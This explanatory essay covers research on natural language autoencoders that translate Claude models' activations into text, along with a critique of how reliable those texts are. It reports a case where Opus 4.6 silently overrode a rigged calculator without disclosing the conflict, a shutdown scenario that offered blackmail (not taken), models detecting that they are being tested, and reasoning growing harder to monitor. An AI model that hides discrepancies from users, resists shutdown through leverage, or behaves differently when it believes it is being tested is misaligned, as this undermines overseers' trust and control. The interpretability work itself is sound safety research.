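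In the team's simplest demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and normally ended the rhyming second line with "rabbit". In the earlier study, Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for possible rhymes at the end of the first line, before writing any of the second. The verbalizer's text for the same point in Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that this model also had the rhyme ready in advance.

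To test whether the model was using what that text described, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions of the text into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Claude's activations at the line break. When they made the change strong enough, the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

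Adding a pattern built from the word "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" without affecting any plan, so the researchers also tried a different kind of edit. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in the background instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and made the corresponding change to the activations. Odd numbers became much more common, although the edit did not mention any particular number.

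The tool has also helped explain why a model gave an answer that contradicted its calculator. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator program rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed the number came from the program. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the program and later went back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the question, and it outweighed the feature for 92 when the model wrote its answer.

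In this case two methods that work differently produced the same account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the autoencoder first, as a quick source of ideas, and then checking those ideas with the slower methods. A single text describes only one layer at one moment, so researchers have to combine several texts to trace how a model got from question to answer.

### A false description can pick out the right thing

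The verbalizer often makes false claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. In texts about the rhyme, it quoted earlier lines that did not exist. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers found that its claims about the general theme of a passage were more reliable than its claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the texts for neighbouring tokens. They could catch these false claims by comparing them with the passage, but they had nothing similar for checking claims about what the model believed or intended.

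Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the scoring method makes such errors unsurprising. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, but not that its description of them is true. Suppose a man at a party asks his friend to take a glass to the woman drinking champagne. She is drinking sparkling water, but the false description still leads the friend to her because she is the only person with a tall glass. If the two friends had practised together for months, they could have used even less accurate descriptions without the friend ever going to the wrong person.

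One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results supports this. As training went on, the reconstructions improved, but the rate of false claims about the passage stayed about the same. If better reconstruction depended mainly on truer description, that rate should have fallen. However, deleting a true claim from a text damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. True claims therefore tend to contribute more to the score, but the effect is too weak to show that any particular sentence is true.

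Editing the text and watching what the model does is a better test, because the outcome doesn't depend on the reconstructor's score. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment with odd and even numbers shows a causal link between the activations and the choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concluded that the text had captured the model's belief about the reward, but Šekrst and Geld deny that the experiment shows this. The altered activations may have worked much like a new line in the instructions, or may have changed a tendency to produce one kind of number, and either would have led to more odd numbers.

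The same disagreement affects the tool's most important use for Anthropic, finding out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but the verbalizer's text described the situation as a constructed scenario. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such remarks were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activations only registered how artificial a prompt looked. A person can likewise find a film set unconvincing without forming any view about who built it or why.

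I think the objection is right about the word "belief", though it matters less for someone who only wants a warning sign.

A developer who learns that a test looks artificial to a model has reason to distrust the test, whether or not the model has any beliefs about it.

### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that needs fewer written steps leaves less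 reasoning to read, so the team wants to inspect activations directly.

Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools. Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In their case studies of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the verbalizer's texts suggested against other evidence, such as attribution graphs or the training data.
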